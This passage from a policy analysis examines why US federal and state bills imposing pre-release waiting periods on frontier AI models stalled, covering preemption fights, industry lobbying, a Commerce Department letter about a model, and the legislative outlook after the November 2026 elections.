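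Trade groups put more effort into preemption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA's chief economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions. It also measures the cost of differing state rules, so it has no bearing on a single federal waiting period.

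Lobbyists who used the innovation argument didn't always win. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, despite the innovation argument for keeping it. StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* (2025) names Cruz as the moratorium's main champion.

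### Other things that stood in the way

Preemption has been the most effective obstacle to waiting periods in bills. It was one of Cruz's grounds on the Senate floor, it dominated complaints about the Great American AI Act, and it probably explains the letter to Utah. It overlaps with the innovation argument, because the usual case for a single federal rulebook is that 50 state rulebooks would slow companies down. But someone can want a single rulebook that includes a 30-day wait, so the two arguments can lead to different positions on a federal bill that offers both.

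Limits on legal authority constrained the president and the states more than Congress. Trump had no statute authorising him to impose a general permit system, but Congress could pass one. A state that passed a waiting period could expect a lawsuit. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Colorado's law dealt with how organisations use AI, not with frontier releases, so the case is only indirect evidence that a state waiting period would meet the same response.

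None of the reported reasons for stopping these bills was a shortage of government testers, though such a shortage is a good reason to doubt that a review would work. Cruz complained that the AI Safety Board would have too much power, which is close to the opposite concern.

Some legislators worried about what a president might do with that power. On the day Trump signed his June order, Senator Warner said he would watch for signs that officials were using early access to pressure companies into changing their products for partisan ends (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent its letter about Fable 5. Members of both parties demanded to know the letter's legal basis, according to Lau and colleagues.

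Warner's fear of misuse didn't stop him from proposing compulsory access in July and again in September, but it may have influenced the FRONTIER Act. The bill requires the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress a written explanation of each emergency order, and it bars other federal officials from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a response to the Fable 5 episode. The limit has a gap because Commerce could still cite a different ground, such as the risk that a model would reach a foreign military intelligence service.

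| Bill | Best-documented obstacle | Innovation or China argument on record |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | The end of its Congress | In the bill's own title |
| S. 2938 | Inaction | Cruz's general remarks about a race with China |
| Warner's September bill | One senator's objection, mainly over agency power and state laws | Yes, China was one of his arguments |
| SB 1047 | The governor's veto, mainly over which models it covered | Yes, innovation but not China |
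| RAISE Act's ban on unsafe release | The governor's demand for uniformity | Yes, from the bill's opponents |
| HB 286 | White House opposition to the whole bill | Not in the quoted passages |

The September bill is the strongest evidence that the race argument stopped a waiting period, because the bill contained a wait and the senator who stopped it mentioned China. A future vote could test how much the argument mattered. Nobody has yet offered Cruz a bill with judicial review, preemption and a 45-day wait. If he rejected such a bill because of the wait, delay would be his real concern.

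### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Cruz will lose his chairmanship. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their congressional vote.

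That figure is weaker support for a waiting period than it looks, because the question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. Someone who voted against a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity prices hasn't necessarily expressed a view on how long the NSA should test a model.

On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would narrow its preemption clause to override only state laws that protect people less than the federal law does. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

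Trahan hasn't published the full text, and the reported changes don't include a waiting period. But the floor could help a state defend one. Under the July version, a developer could have argued that a state waiting period was a new obligation on one of the three protected subjects. Under a floor, the state could answer that a wait protects people more than the federal law does. The meaning of "more protective" would still have to be decided, and a court might not think that delaying a useful model qualifies. But a state is more likely to try because Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November.

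Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act is the most direct proposal for a wait. They introduced it on 10 November, less than two months before the end of the current Congress. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. Unless Congress acts unusually fast, the bill will lapse in January, as S. 5616 did, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. That would be evidence that the bill ran out of time, not that arguments about China stopped it.

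Many of the other proposals call for something stronger or narrower instead of a short wait. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. That pause has no fixed end, unlike an objection window. Representative Ted Lieu wants companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security to be able to order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophes. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

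Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will also be in the new House. His agenda includes independently verified safety standards and fines for breaking them. Crowell & Moring's summary of it doesn't mention a waiting period, so he apparently still prefers setting standards for developers to controlling when they may release models.

The new majority still talks about competition. A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, promised comprehensive legislation that would keep America "at the forefront of innovation", according to WFTV. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which wants to reduce the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership.

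Trump will still be president, and his June order disclaimed any compulsory "preclearance" of new models. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republican votes, possibly including Hawley's. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, an override would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.
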